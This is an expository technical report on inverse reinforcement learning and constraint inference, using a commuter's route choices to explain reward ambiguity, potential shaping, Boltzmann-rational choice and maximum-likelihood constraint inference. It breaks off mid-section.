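# Inferring an agent's constraints and preferences from its behaviour, and how noisy or aggregate data limits it

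## The problem of working back from behaviour to goals and limits

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent (a person, animal or machine) wants from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a designer specifies a numerical reward and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. IRL is called inverse because it works back from behaviour to the reward. Constraint inference is a companion problem in which the observer takes the goal as known and infers what the agent may not or cannot do in pursuing it.

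One practical reason to infer rewards from behaviour is that they are often hard to specify directly. In chess, a program can learn to play superbly from a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Cleaning a table and scrambling an egg have no such simple reward, examples that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) takes from earlier work on learning from human feedback. But a person can demonstrate either task, and a reward inferred from the demonstration can then be used to train a machine.

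Economists also infer preferences from behaviour, but they do it to predict what people would do under an untried policy. Rawat and Rust survey this field, called dynamic discrete choice, alongside IRL. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data give almost no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to compute how the market would settle at other rates.

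### A commuter, three routes and some definitions

Suppose a commuter cycles to work by one of three routes. The park path takes 10 minutes, the river road 12 and the ring road 15. A log of ten working days contains eight river trips, two ring trips and no park trips.

The usual model for such behaviour is a *Markov decision process*. It specifies a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward at each step. The commuter's states are home, the three routes and the office, and the actions at home are the three turnings. Each turning always leads to its route, though a drawbridge on the river road would introduce chance. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many models add a discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later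 rewards count for less. The example omits it because discounting hardly matters over a quarter of an hour.

The *reward function* is the set of numbers that represent what the agent is trying to obtain. Here it is minus one for every minute on the road, so the routes are worth −10, −12 and −15. A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. Always taking the river road is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at the front door. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one episode, such as home, turn towards the river, river road, ride on, office. Researchers call a trajectory a *demonstration* once an observer uses it to infer something, even if the commuter never meant to demonstrate anything.

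A *hard constraint* is a set of states the agent never enters or actions it never takes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) illustrates this with a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular engine may be unable to exceed 4 m/s². The model handles both limits in the same way, by excluding the state-action pairs that break them.

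A *soft constraint* limits the average or total of some cost, but single episodes may exceed the limit. Suppose the ring road takes 15 minutes, all of it beside heavy traffic, the other routes have no traffic, and the commuter wants to average at most 3 minutes of fumes per trip. Taking the ring road on two trips in ten gives an average of exactly 3 minutes, so the constraint allows it, although each of those two trips has five times that much. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define hard and soft constraints in the same way. Both require the expected cost to stay at or below a threshold, and the constraint is hard when the threshold equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have. In this example the lowest cost is zero minutes of fumes, so a hard constraint would rule out the ring road on every trip.

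### From control theory to decision processes

The engineer Rudolf Kalman posed the inverse problem for control systems in 1964. A control law is a rule that turns the measured state of a system, such as an aircraft's deviation from its course, into a correction. Engineers usually start with a measure of performance and derive the law that optimizes it, but Kalman started with the law and asked for every measure that it would optimize. He confined the question to linear systems with quadratic costs, where he could give a complete analysis.

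The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the question for learning agents in 1998. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that he hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are difficult to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers to new circumstances better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable without changing the goal.

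In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell gave the problem its standard form, which is to find the missing reward in a Markov decision process from optimal behaviour in it. They considered the case where the observer knows the agent's entire policy and the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of trajectories. In both cases, many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

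Constraint inference uses the same process and demonstrations, but the unknown is the agent's constraints. Scobee and Sastry assume a nominal reward, such as "minimise time to the goal", and look for the constraints that best explain why the demonstrations depart from what that reward alone would produce. Fixing the reward is a deliberate simplification. As Liu and colleagues explain, different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour, so researchers fix one to have some hope of finding the other.

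### Explaining behaviour and copying it

Imitation learning aims only to produce a policy that acts as the demonstrator did. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a program learns directly which action goes with which state. A clone of the commuter would take the river road on 80% of mornings and the ring road on 20%, but it would not represent the commuter's reasons for choosing either.

That is good enough while nothing changes. But if roadworks lengthen the river road trip to 20 minutes, the clone still takes that road four days out of five. A model in which the commuter wants a short trip and, for whatever reason, does not use the park predicts a switch to the ring road on about 92% of days, by the choice formula set out below. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data* that it is unclear what a cloned policy should do in a state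 that the examples do not cover, whereas an inferred reward still gives every action there a value. Cloning errors can also cascade, because one wrong action may take the clone off the expert's trajectory and into situations for which it has no examples.

Inferring preferences from behaviour has improved route recommendations on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe work by Barnes and colleagues, who used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a reward function with 360 million parameters, covering trade-offs such as distance against traffic, hills and scenery. This improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

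Inferring a reward keeps its advantage over copying behaviour only if the inferred reward is correct. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose reward, estimated in a city, reflects features of city traffic as well as the drivers' preferences. In the countryside, it may fail much as a car that simply copied the drivers would. The aims of inferring a reward and copying behaviour also overlap. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Pieter Abbeel and Ng infer a reward in order to perform the expert's task. They need only match the expert's average totals of the properties that enter the reward, such as distance or time, and many different rewards would allow this.

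### Choosing well, but not every time

If the commuter always took the best route and cared only about minutes, a single river trip would refute the model. People are less regular than that, and most work allows for it by assuming that the agent is *Boltzmann-rational*: the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its value, so that better options are likelier but not certain. For the commuter,

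P(route) = exp(β × reward of route) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all three routes.

The number β measures how closely choices follow the reward. With β = 0.5 per minute the exponents are −5, −6 and −7.5, and the exponentials are 0.00674, 0.00248 and 0.00055, which add up to 0.00977. Dividing each by that sum gives the park path 69% of trips, the river road 25% and the ring road 6%. Other values of β spread the choices out or sharpen them:

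| β per minute | Park path | River road | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

In a task with several steps, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus whatever the agent can expect to collect afterwards.

The exponential can be derived from assumptions about the odds of choosing one option over another. Luce proposed in 1959 that these odds should not depend on what else is on offer. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) uses a slightly stronger version, in which the odds depend only on the difference in value between the two options. The commuter's odds of park over river (2 minutes' difference), multiplied by the odds of river over ring (3 minutes), must then equal the odds of park over ring (5 minutes). If better options must also be more likely, only an exponential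 satisfies this for every set of differences. With β = 0.5, the odds are 2.72, 4.48 and 12.2, and the third is the product of the first two.

Luce's condition has a known weakness when options are similar. Suppose the river road splits into two lanes, one on each bank, both taking 12 minutes. The formula now counts four options, and the park's share falls from 69% to 55%, though the extra lane makes no meaningful difference to the commuter. *LESS is More* (2020) discusses this as the duplicates problem and looks for a model better suited to trajectories, where near-copies are common. Pitis likewise regards the condition as compelling for independent options but thinks it fails for similar ones.

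Economists and IRL researchers interpret the randomness differently. Economists commonly suppose that the commuter takes the best route every morning, given things the observer cannot see, such as a headwind or a parcel to post. If these hidden influences follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, the choices look exactly Boltzmann-rational from outside. IRL researchers more often treat the spread as error, or as a feature of the policy itself. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same formula for an agent who settles for a result that is good enough on average. So a split of 69, 25 and 6 percent is not enough to tell whether the commuter chooses perfectly for private reasons or chooses carelessly.

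### Ten days without the park

To infer a reward from behaviour, the observer picks a candidate reward, works out how an agent with that reward would behave, and calculates how probable the recorded behaviour would then be. The observer gives more credence to candidates that make the record more probable, using Bayes' rule if they started with a prior belief about rewards.

The candidate "minus minutes", with β = 0.5, predicts about seven park trips in ten days. The log has none, which would have a chance of less than one in 100,000 under this candidate. The candidate does better on the two roads, where it predicts about 4.5 river trips for each ring trip and the log has 4. Minutes seem to matter to this commuter, but something else explains the lack of park trips.

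The commuter may avoid the park path because a by-law forbids cycling there, or because a fallen tree has made it impassable. The commuter may also dislike the park. If each minute in it feels like two, the formula predicts that only 1.5% of trips will use the path, so ten days without one would not be surprising. Or the commuter may wrongly believe the path is closed, having seen a sign last spring that the keepers have since taken down. The commuter may also take the river road out of habit, having learned it years ago and not compared routes since. Or perhaps the commuter rides through the park quite often, but the phone that keeps the log loses its signal under the trees and records those trips as being on the river road.

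These explanations all fit the ten days of data, but they have different implications for what an observer should do next. If told that the path is open, the misinformed commuter would go through the park tomorrow, while the one who dislikes the park would keep to the same route. A planner who reads the log as evidence of dislike might let the path decay when it only needed the tree moved. Jeon and colleagues identify the set of options as one source of the problem. An observer of demonstrations never sees the options from which the agent chose and has to assume them, and a wrong assumption can spoil the inference about the reward. The log doesn't record whether the commuter had the park as an option.

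The usual inference methods avoid this problem by ruling out most of the explanations beforehand. They assume that the agent chooses well, either perfectly or with noise of a known form. They also assume that the observer and the agent both have an accurate model of the environment. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that never model the environment explicitly depend on the agent's beliefs being accurate.

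The records must also be complete and correct. Arora and Doshi define the problem as one in which the trajectories are "perfectly observed", and Kangasrääsiö and Kaski say that noise-free observation of states and actions is probably the most common formulation. Finally, one agent with one set of aims must have produced the whole record. If two people in a household share the bicycle, the eight river trips and the two ring trips may reflect one person's consistent preference for the river and the other's for the ring. This report tests each of these assumptions below, but the goal can remain undetermined even when all of them hold.

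## Why perfect behaviour still fits many different goals

Suppose the observer has far more than ten days of records. They know the commuter's exact policy, the street layout and the time each route takes, and the commuter never makes a mistake. Even then, infinitely many reward functions would fit the behaviour.

### What perfect choice rules out

If an agent chooses perfectly, no other policy would earn it more. A candidate reward r therefore fits a policy π when

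J(π, r) = the largest J(π′, r) that any policy π′ achieves,

where J(π, r) is the average total reward that an agent collects by following π. The rewards that pass this test form the *feasible set*, a term that Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, trace to work by Metelli and colleagues in 2021.

Ng and Russell had already turned the requirement into inequalities in 2000. They gave each state a reward and required, for every alternative action a, that

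(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a is the same table when the agent takes action a instead. I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The left-hand side therefore compares the expected value of the next state under the observed action with its expected value under a. In every state, the observed action must do at least as well as a.

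If R is zero everywhere, the left-hand side is zero and the condition holds. An agent with this reward has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so every policy is optimal in every environment, and no behaviour can rule out the zero reward.

If a commuter rides by the river every day, the condition requires only that the river road be worth at least as much as either the park path or the ring road. Rewards of −20, −12 and −15 for park, river and ring satisfy it, and so do 0, 1 and 0, or −1000, 5 and 5. A reward equal to minus the travel time in minutes does not, because the park path is quicker than the river road. The actual log of eight river trips and two ring trips is harder to explain as perfect choice. A perfect chooser uses two routes only when they are exactly tied, so the ring road would have to be worth as much as the river road despite taking three minutes longer.

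Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ng and Russell preferred those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a clear margin. Rawat and Rust report Ziebart and colleagues' objection that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so they don't clearly beat the alternatives under any single reward. They also report Ramachandran and Amir's finding that the margin rule picks the most probable reward for an observer who already believed that most rewards are close to zero. The rule therefore relies on that prior belief, rather than the behaviour, to choose among the rewards that fit.

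### Moving reward around without changing behaviour

Excluding the zero reward by hand would not help much, because any reward has countless equivalents. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a large family of them. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called *potential shaping*. Each state's (discounted) potential is added when the agent enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel over a whole trajectory. Only the starting state's potential remains, provided that the potential at the end is zero or the end is so far off that discounting removes it. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), so their ranking doesn't change.

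For the commuter, let Φ be 5 on the river road and 0 everywhere else, with no discounting:

| | Turning at home | Riding the road | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| River road, original reward | 0 | −12 | −12 |
| River road, shaped reward | +5 | −17 | −12 |
| Ring road, either reward | 0 | −15 | −15 |

Under the original reward, the commuter just dislikes spending time on the road. Under the shaped reward, the commuter enjoys turning towards the river, then dislikes the rest of the ride more than its length alone would explain. Both would leave identical logs as long as the streets stayed the same.

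The original and shaped rewards lead to different predictions when the streets change. Suppose a diversion sends everyone who turns towards the river onto the ring road, without adding any travel time, and the park remains unused. Under the original reward, both turnings now lead to a trip worth −15, so the choice formula predicts an even split. The shaped reward still adds a bonus of 5 for turning towards the river, which makes that trip worth −10. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts that the commuter will turn that way on 92% of mornings.

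The prediction is wrong because the shaped reward in the table is given for the *action* of turning. If the bonus depended on reaching the river road, as in the 1999 formula, the diversion would remove it and the prediction would be correct. But in the original streets turning always leads to the river road, so we can't use records from those streets to distinguish a bonus for turning from a bonus for arriving. Rawat and Rust point out more generally that rewards equivalent under one set of transition probabilities can imply different behaviour under another.

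### What the frequencies add

A perfect chooser reveals which option is best and nothing about how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more, because it takes the second-best option more often when the gap is small. If Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, then for any two actions a and b

log(probability of a ÷ probability of b) = β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

The commuter takes the river road four times as often as the ring road. Dividing the logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by β = 0.5 per minute shows that the river road is worth about 2.8 minutes more than the ring road, close to the true difference of three minutes in riding time. The same calculation works for the park path as long as its share of trips is above zero. If the commuter took the park path once in a thousand trips, it would be worth about 13 minutes less than the river road. A share of exactly zero has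 no logarithm, and no finite reward can produce it, which is one reason to represent such avoidance as a hard constraint.

These are differences in total value, and the observer still has to divide them between the immediate reward and what comes later. Write V(s) for the value of being in state s. For a Boltzmann-rational agent this is a smoothed version of the value of the best action, (1/β) × log of the sum of exp(βQ(s, a)) over all actions. The choice formula then becomes

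π(a|s) = exp(β × [Q(s, a) − V(s)]).

Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward r(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′).

The policy determines the first term, but V can be any function. Whichever V we choose, an agent with the reward r computed from the last line will behave exactly as observed. This works because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the exponentials of βQ add up to exp(βV(s)), and the chosen V satisfies its definition.

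The last two terms are potential shaping again, with −V as the potential. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that shaping never alters a Boltzmann-rational policy. Once the observer knows β, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, shaping is also the only ambiguity left in the reward. Kang credits this converse to the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and, in IRL terms, to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021).

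The simplest choice is V = 0, which makes the reward (1/β) log π(a|s), the scaled logarithm of the policy itself. For the commuter, turning towards the river then has a reward of −0.4, turning towards the ring road has −3.2, and riding has a reward of zero. This reward fits the commuter's choice between the two roads perfectly, but it is an absurd description of what the commuter wants. Inferring a reward of this form can also amount to copying behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a standard IRL method, when it searches only among rewards of this form, is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood. An observer who wants IRL to do more than copy behaviour has to add information or assumptions beyond the behaviour itself.

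Some questions can be answered without knowing which reward is the true one. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) shows that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same. Always riding by the river beats always taking the ring road by 3.2 − 0.4 = 2.8 minutes, and every other reward that fits gives the same difference. The log-policy reward also correctly predicts what the agent will do if someone removes an option and leaves the others unchanged. So the observer can safely predict the effect of closing the river road, but not the effect of a diversion that changes where its turning leads.

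### Reward scale and β

All of these calculations took β as known. The choice formula contains β and the reward only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A commuter who cares a great deal about the difference between the roads but chooses carelessly is indistinguishable from one who cares a little and chooses with care:

| β per minute | Advantage of river road over ring road |
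|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.9 minutes |
| 0.5 | 2.8 minutes |
| 1 | 1.4 minutes |

Van der Laan and colleagues follow the usual practice of setting the scale to 1 and expressing all rewards in the resulting units. This is harmless when predicting one agent's choices. But comparing two people's rewards in these units would be a mistake, because a larger number might reflect either a stronger preference or less randomness in that person's choices.

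One reliable fact from outside the log would let the observer work out β. If the observer knew that the commuter cared only about minutes, the true gap of three minutes would give β = 1.39 ÷ 3, or 0.46. But the observer would then be supplying part of the reward in order to learn β, so the log would no longer be evidence for that part.

### The economists' remedy

Economists met the same problem in dynamic discrete choice, the field in which John Rust modelled when a bus company replaces its engines. Kang proves that the economists' model, in which the agent chooses perfectly and hidden influences on its choices follow a Gumbel distribution, obeys the same equations and generates the same distribution of trajectories as the IRL model, in which the agent gets a bonus for randomness. A result in one field about what can be identified from behaviour therefore also holds in the other.

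In a state with three actions, the observer has three rewards to find but only two free probabilities to work from, because the three probabilities must sum to one. The observer is one number short in every state. Magnac and Thesmar supply that number by assuming a reward, often zero, for one action in each state. Economists call this normalizing, and Kang calls the chosen action an *anchor action*.

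Kang's proof that this suffices is also a recipe. At the anchor action the reward is zero, so the formula for r above turns into an equation for V alone:

V(s) = γ × expected V(s′) after the anchor action − (1/β) log π(anchor|s).

With γ below 1, this equation has exactly one solution. Once the observer has V, the formula gives the reward of every other action. The commuter's case is simpler because the commuter makes only one real choice. If the observer sets the ring trip's value at −15, the river trip must be worth −12.2.

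Sometimes the observer can reasonably assume the reward for one action. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on people who read fiction in instalments and can stop at any point. Lee and colleagues assumed that stopping gives zero reward, then and afterwards, which let them separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next. More generally, van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can fix the average reward across several actions, perhaps using separate data that includes recorded rewards.

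Kang describes the anchor as a normalization rather than a restriction, because for any policy, some reward with the required zeros will reproduce it. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor still fits the behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. Both descriptions are correct, since Kang's concerns fitting observed behaviour and theirs concerns predicting behaviour after a change. If abandoning a story halfway annoys readers, a model that sets the reward of stopping to zero will overstate how much they enjoy reading on. The model will fit their current behaviour as well as the true reward does, but its predictions may fail when the publisher rearranges the episodes.

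IRL researchers have tried to restrict the form of the reward instead. Fu and colleagues introduced adversarial IRL, in which a program learns the reward and the potential as separate parts while training a policy to imitate the expert. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which experimenters disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant" after training. The learned reward allowed the ant to develop a new crawling gait, while a policy from a related method without the separation failed completely.

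According to Kang, the separation is sound only if the reward depends on the state and not on the action, each action's outcome is certain, the states are suitably connected and covered by the data, and the training reaches its exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the shaping ambiguity returns. For the commuter, a reward that depends only on the state rules out the bonus for turning towards the river, since all three turnings happen in the same state. Some ambiguity remains, because every trip passes from home to a road to the office, so an equal penalty on all three roads could just as well be a penalty on leaving home.

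### Working with the whole set

An observer can keep every reward that fits the evidence instead of choosing one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of evidence as a condition that the true reward must meet. The evidence might be a demonstration by an optimal agent, or a person's statement that one trajectory is no better than another. The rewards that meet all the conditions form the feasible set, and further evidence can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

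The set is hard to compute when there are many states. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can learn it efficiently in large problems without further assumptions, even when rewards and transition probabilities are simple combinations of known features. They suggest measuring how nearly a given reward fits by how much less the agent earned under that reward than the best policy would have. Under "minus minutes", the commuter's mixture of routes averages −12.6 and the best policy, always taking the park, earns −10, so the shortfall is 2.6 minutes. If the park is off limits, the best policy earns −12 and the shortfall drops to 0.6 minutes.

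In some problems, algorithms can estimate this shortfall efficiently even though they can't do the same for the full set. Shrinking any reward towards zero also shrinks its shortfall, so the measure needs a fixed scale. Lazzati and colleagues restrict rewards to between −1 and 1. A reward of zero everywhere still has no shortfall, so a small shortfall shows that a reward is possible, not that it is likely.

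### Watching the same agent somewhere else

An observer could also use the diversion that confounded the commuter's two rewards to tell them apart. Records of the commuter's turnings before and after it would show either an even split or a strong preference for the river turning, which would rule out one of the rewards. Rawat and Rust report that Cao and colleagues proved this more generally. Observing a Boltzmann-rational agent in two environments determines its reward up to a constant if the environments' transition probabilities differ enough.

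Different environments can have different harmless shapings, so a false reward fits the agent's behaviour in two environments only if it differs from the true reward by a shaping that is harmless in both. The environments differ enough to identify the reward up to a constant when adding a constant is the only such shaping. If the city resurfaces the roads and every turning still leads to the same place, a second year of records doesn't rule out any more rewards. The agent must also keep the same reward in both environments, and the observer must know how both work.

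Demonstrations are often hard to obtain, so the observer's choice of environments matters. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who requests demonstrations in one environment at a time from a list. For each environment, they calculate how sensitive the agent's best policy is to each part of the reward. If changing a part would not alter the policy there, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal that part. Their method first cycles through the whole list to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly picks the environment expected to give the most new information.

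They measure success by how much reward an agent would lose, in the worst listed environment, by following the inferred goal instead of the true one. After the initial cycle, the guaranteed bound on this loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, however many environments are listed. In an unlisted environment, the agent may have a further loss that never shrinks, because the best policy there can depend on parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal.

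In one experiment, the agent had to reach and wait at one of three goals, and the method could choose among 100 randomly generated mazes. Choosing mazes actively from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that simple rotation reached with 100. The method often picked mazes in which walls cut off every goal. The agent wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that it valued all the squares it could reach equally. Active choice had no advantage when all the environments revealed the same information.

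The version that did best in the mazes skipped the initial cycle that the guarantee depends on, so the theory does not yet explain the best results. The theory also assumes that the observer knows β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. The approach suits a laboratory or a simulator, where the observer can easily rearrange the environment, but someone observing a commuter would have to wait for roadworks to change the available routes.

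### Deciding without knowing which reward is right

Often nobody can arrange a second environment, but someone must still make a decision. Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They recommend choosing the decision whose worst result across all the rewards in the set is least bad.

Suppose a planner wants to know how many minutes the river road's advantage is worth to the commuter, and knows only that β lies between 0.4 and 0.8. The advantage is then between 1.7 and 3.5 minutes. The midpoint, 2.6, is off by at most 0.9 minutes, whereas an arbitrary figure from the range could be off by 1.7.

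Lazzati and Metelli give a larger example in which a simulated person called Alice attaches different values to a ball, a square and a triangle lying on a three-lane road. The task is to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. Her true preference is 0.39 in favour of steering right. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the rewards still in the feasible set imply values from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which is wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes negative values, these six pieces of evidence do not establish which policy Alice prefers.

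The approach finds the best available guarantee and calculates how good it is, but that guarantee may still be too weak to act on. If the worst case is unacceptable, the only options are gathering more evidence or accepting a weaker assurance. The guarantee also holds only if the true reward is in the set, which depends on having the right model of how the agent chooses.

### Predicting an agent whose reward is known

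Knowing an agent's reward completely would not always be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions, because its choices also depend on its beliefs about the world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an observer who sees an AI system's decisions and the resulting utility, but not the system's model of cause and effect. They assume that the system chooses optimally according to that model, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the system has been operating.

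In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B, and the outcome also depends on blood pressure. We want to predict which treatment it will prefer when a second drug holds patients' blood pressure at a particular level. In the existing data, 40% of patients have that level naturally. Treatment B succeeds for all of them and treatment A for half, which gives B an advantage of 20 percentage points across the whole population. The other 60% have never been observed at that level, so they could add up to 60 points in favour of either treatment. Combining the two groups, the system may believe that B is better by as much as 80 points or that A is better by as much as 40.

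Both beliefs are consistent with everything the observer has seen. Bellot and colleagues give an exact criterion for when an observer can rule out a decision, and here it rules out neither treatment. The range narrows as the new condition becomes more common in the old data. If 90% of patients already had the blood pressure in question, and the treatments succeeded among them at the same rates as before, that group would put B ahead by 45 points across the whole population. The remaining 10% could shift the total by at most 10 points either way, so the observer could be sure that the system would choose B.

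## How constraints are inferred from what an agent avoids

The park path is the commuter's quickest route, but in ten days the commuter never takes it. An observer who already knows that the commuter wants a short trip can infer that something probably rules the path out. All constraint inference relies on this step. Methods differ in how they find options better than the ones the agent chose, and in how much they conclude from the agent not taking them.

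Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned the idea into a procedure for robots. For each demonstration, they generate trajectories that score better on the demonstrator's objective, start and end in the same places, and obey the limits the observer already knows, such as how hard a motor can push. If the demonstrator chose perfectly, each of these better-scoring trajectories must break some unknown constraint. They then divide the space into cells and search for a way to label each cell safe or unsafe so that every cell on a demonstration is safe and every better-scoring trajectory passes through at least one unsafe cell.

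For a trip along the river, the only faster route is the park path, so some part of that path must be unsafe. A locked gate at either end or a fallen tree in the middle would explain the choice equally well. The trip gives no information about the ring road, because that route is slower than the river.

The two ring trips are a problem for this reasoning because both other routes were quicker. If the commuter always chose perfectly, a ring trip would imply that the river road was unsafe too, yet the commuter rode it eight times. Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect demonstrators by assuming only that a demonstration is at most some fixed percentage worse than the best safe trajectory. At 25%, a 15-minute ring trip implies that no safe route takes less than 12 minutes, which rules out the park path but not the river road. At 50%, the threshold drops to 10 minutes and the log no longer rules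 out either route. The conclusion therefore depends on the tolerance the observer chooses.

### The constraint that makes the log most likely

Scobee and Sastry use the Boltzmann-rational model instead of a fixed tolerance. A constraint C gives every forbidden trajectory a probability of zero, and the remaining trajectories share the total in proportion to their exponentials. If C forbids none of the N recorded trips, the probability of the log is

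P(log | C) = exp(β × total reward of the recorded trips) ÷ Z(C)^N,

where Z(C) is the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the trajectories that C still allows. If C forbids even one recorded trip, the probability of the log is zero.

The numerator depends only on what the agent did, so it is the same for every constraint that allows the recorded trips. Among these constraints, only a smaller Z(C) can make the log more likely. Each trajectory contributes to Z(C) in proportion to its probability under the unconstrained model, so the log is most likely under the constraint that removes the most probability from that model while still allowing every recorded trip. Scobee and Sastry give all constraints equal prior probability, so this is also the most probable constraint given the log.

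The commuter's three exponentials add up to 0.00977 with β = 0.5. Closing the park removes 0.00674 and leaves 0.00303, which makes each park-free day 3.22 times more likely. Over ten days the factor is 3.22¹⁰, or about 120,000. An observer who started with odds of a thousand to one against a closed park would end up at about 120 to 1 in favour. The model with the park closed also predicts the rest of the log well, with 82% of trips on the river road and 18% on the ring road.

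The factor depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1 per minute, the factor is only about 200, because a commuter who chooses that carelessly would often not take the park path even without a constraint against it.

### Why an unrestricted search forbids too much

Suppose the commuter could also take a canal towpath, which takes 25 minutes. With the park closed, the model predicts that the commuter will use the towpath about once in 800 trips, so its absence from a ten-day log is almost no evidence that it is forbidden. But banning it still makes the log about 1% more likely, since the ban doesn't rule out any recorded trip. Banning anything else the commuter didn't do also makes the log more likely. If any combination of state-action pairs can be a constraint, the most likely constraint is therefore always the one that forbids everything absent from the record.

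Scobee and Sastry consider restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large ones. They settle on a greedy algorithm that adds one small constraint at a time, each forbidding a single state, action or feature (a measured property of a step, such as being on grass):

1. For each candidate, calculate the proportion of trajectories that the current model expects to include it at least once.
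2. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration.
3. Add the remaining candidate with the highest proportion, then update the model and repeat.

Greedy selection may miss the best combination of constraints. However, the first two constraints it picks remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and longer lists remove at least 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

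The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the fit. Scobee and Sastry measure the fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the predicted distribution of trajectories matches the recorded one and grows as the two differ more. In the commuter example, closing the park reduces the divergence from 1.17 to about 0.002. Banning the towpath as well would reduce it by only about another 0.001, far below the threshold of 0.1 that they use in their main tests, so the algorithm adds no constraint after the park.

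They chose this measure because the divergence depends only on the proportions in a log, while the log's probability also depends on its length. This protects against reading too much into short logs but discards evidence from long ones. In 10,000 trips, the model predicts about 12 on the towpath. If there were none, adding a ban to the model would make the log about 200,000 times more likely, but the divergence would improve by the same 0.001 and the algorithm would still not infer a ban.

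Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9-by-9 grid, where simulated agents had to get from one bottom corner to the other by a short path. With 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden cells. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would rarely make that move anyway. The algorithm inferred more constraints that did not exist (false positives) when the threshold was lower, and fewer when it had more demonstrations. With under ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints could fit the data closely even though many of them were false.

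Researchers recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after inferring a nominal reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The algorithm found the obstacle but did not mark every square it covered, because ruling out the marked squares already made paths through the others unlikely. It also marked three empty squares. A lower threshold might have marked the rest of the obstacle, but would probably have marked more empty squares too.

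### Constraints as opposing forces

When a choice is a matter of degree, such as how fast to ride, an observer can infer a constraint from the level the agent chooses, without listing the alternatives. Suppose the commuter's reward for riding at v km/h is −(v − 20)², which is highest at 20, but the logged speed is a steady 15. At 15, the reward is still rising with speed, with a slope of 10. A rider who is choosing well would stay at 15 only if something fully offset the gain from riding faster.

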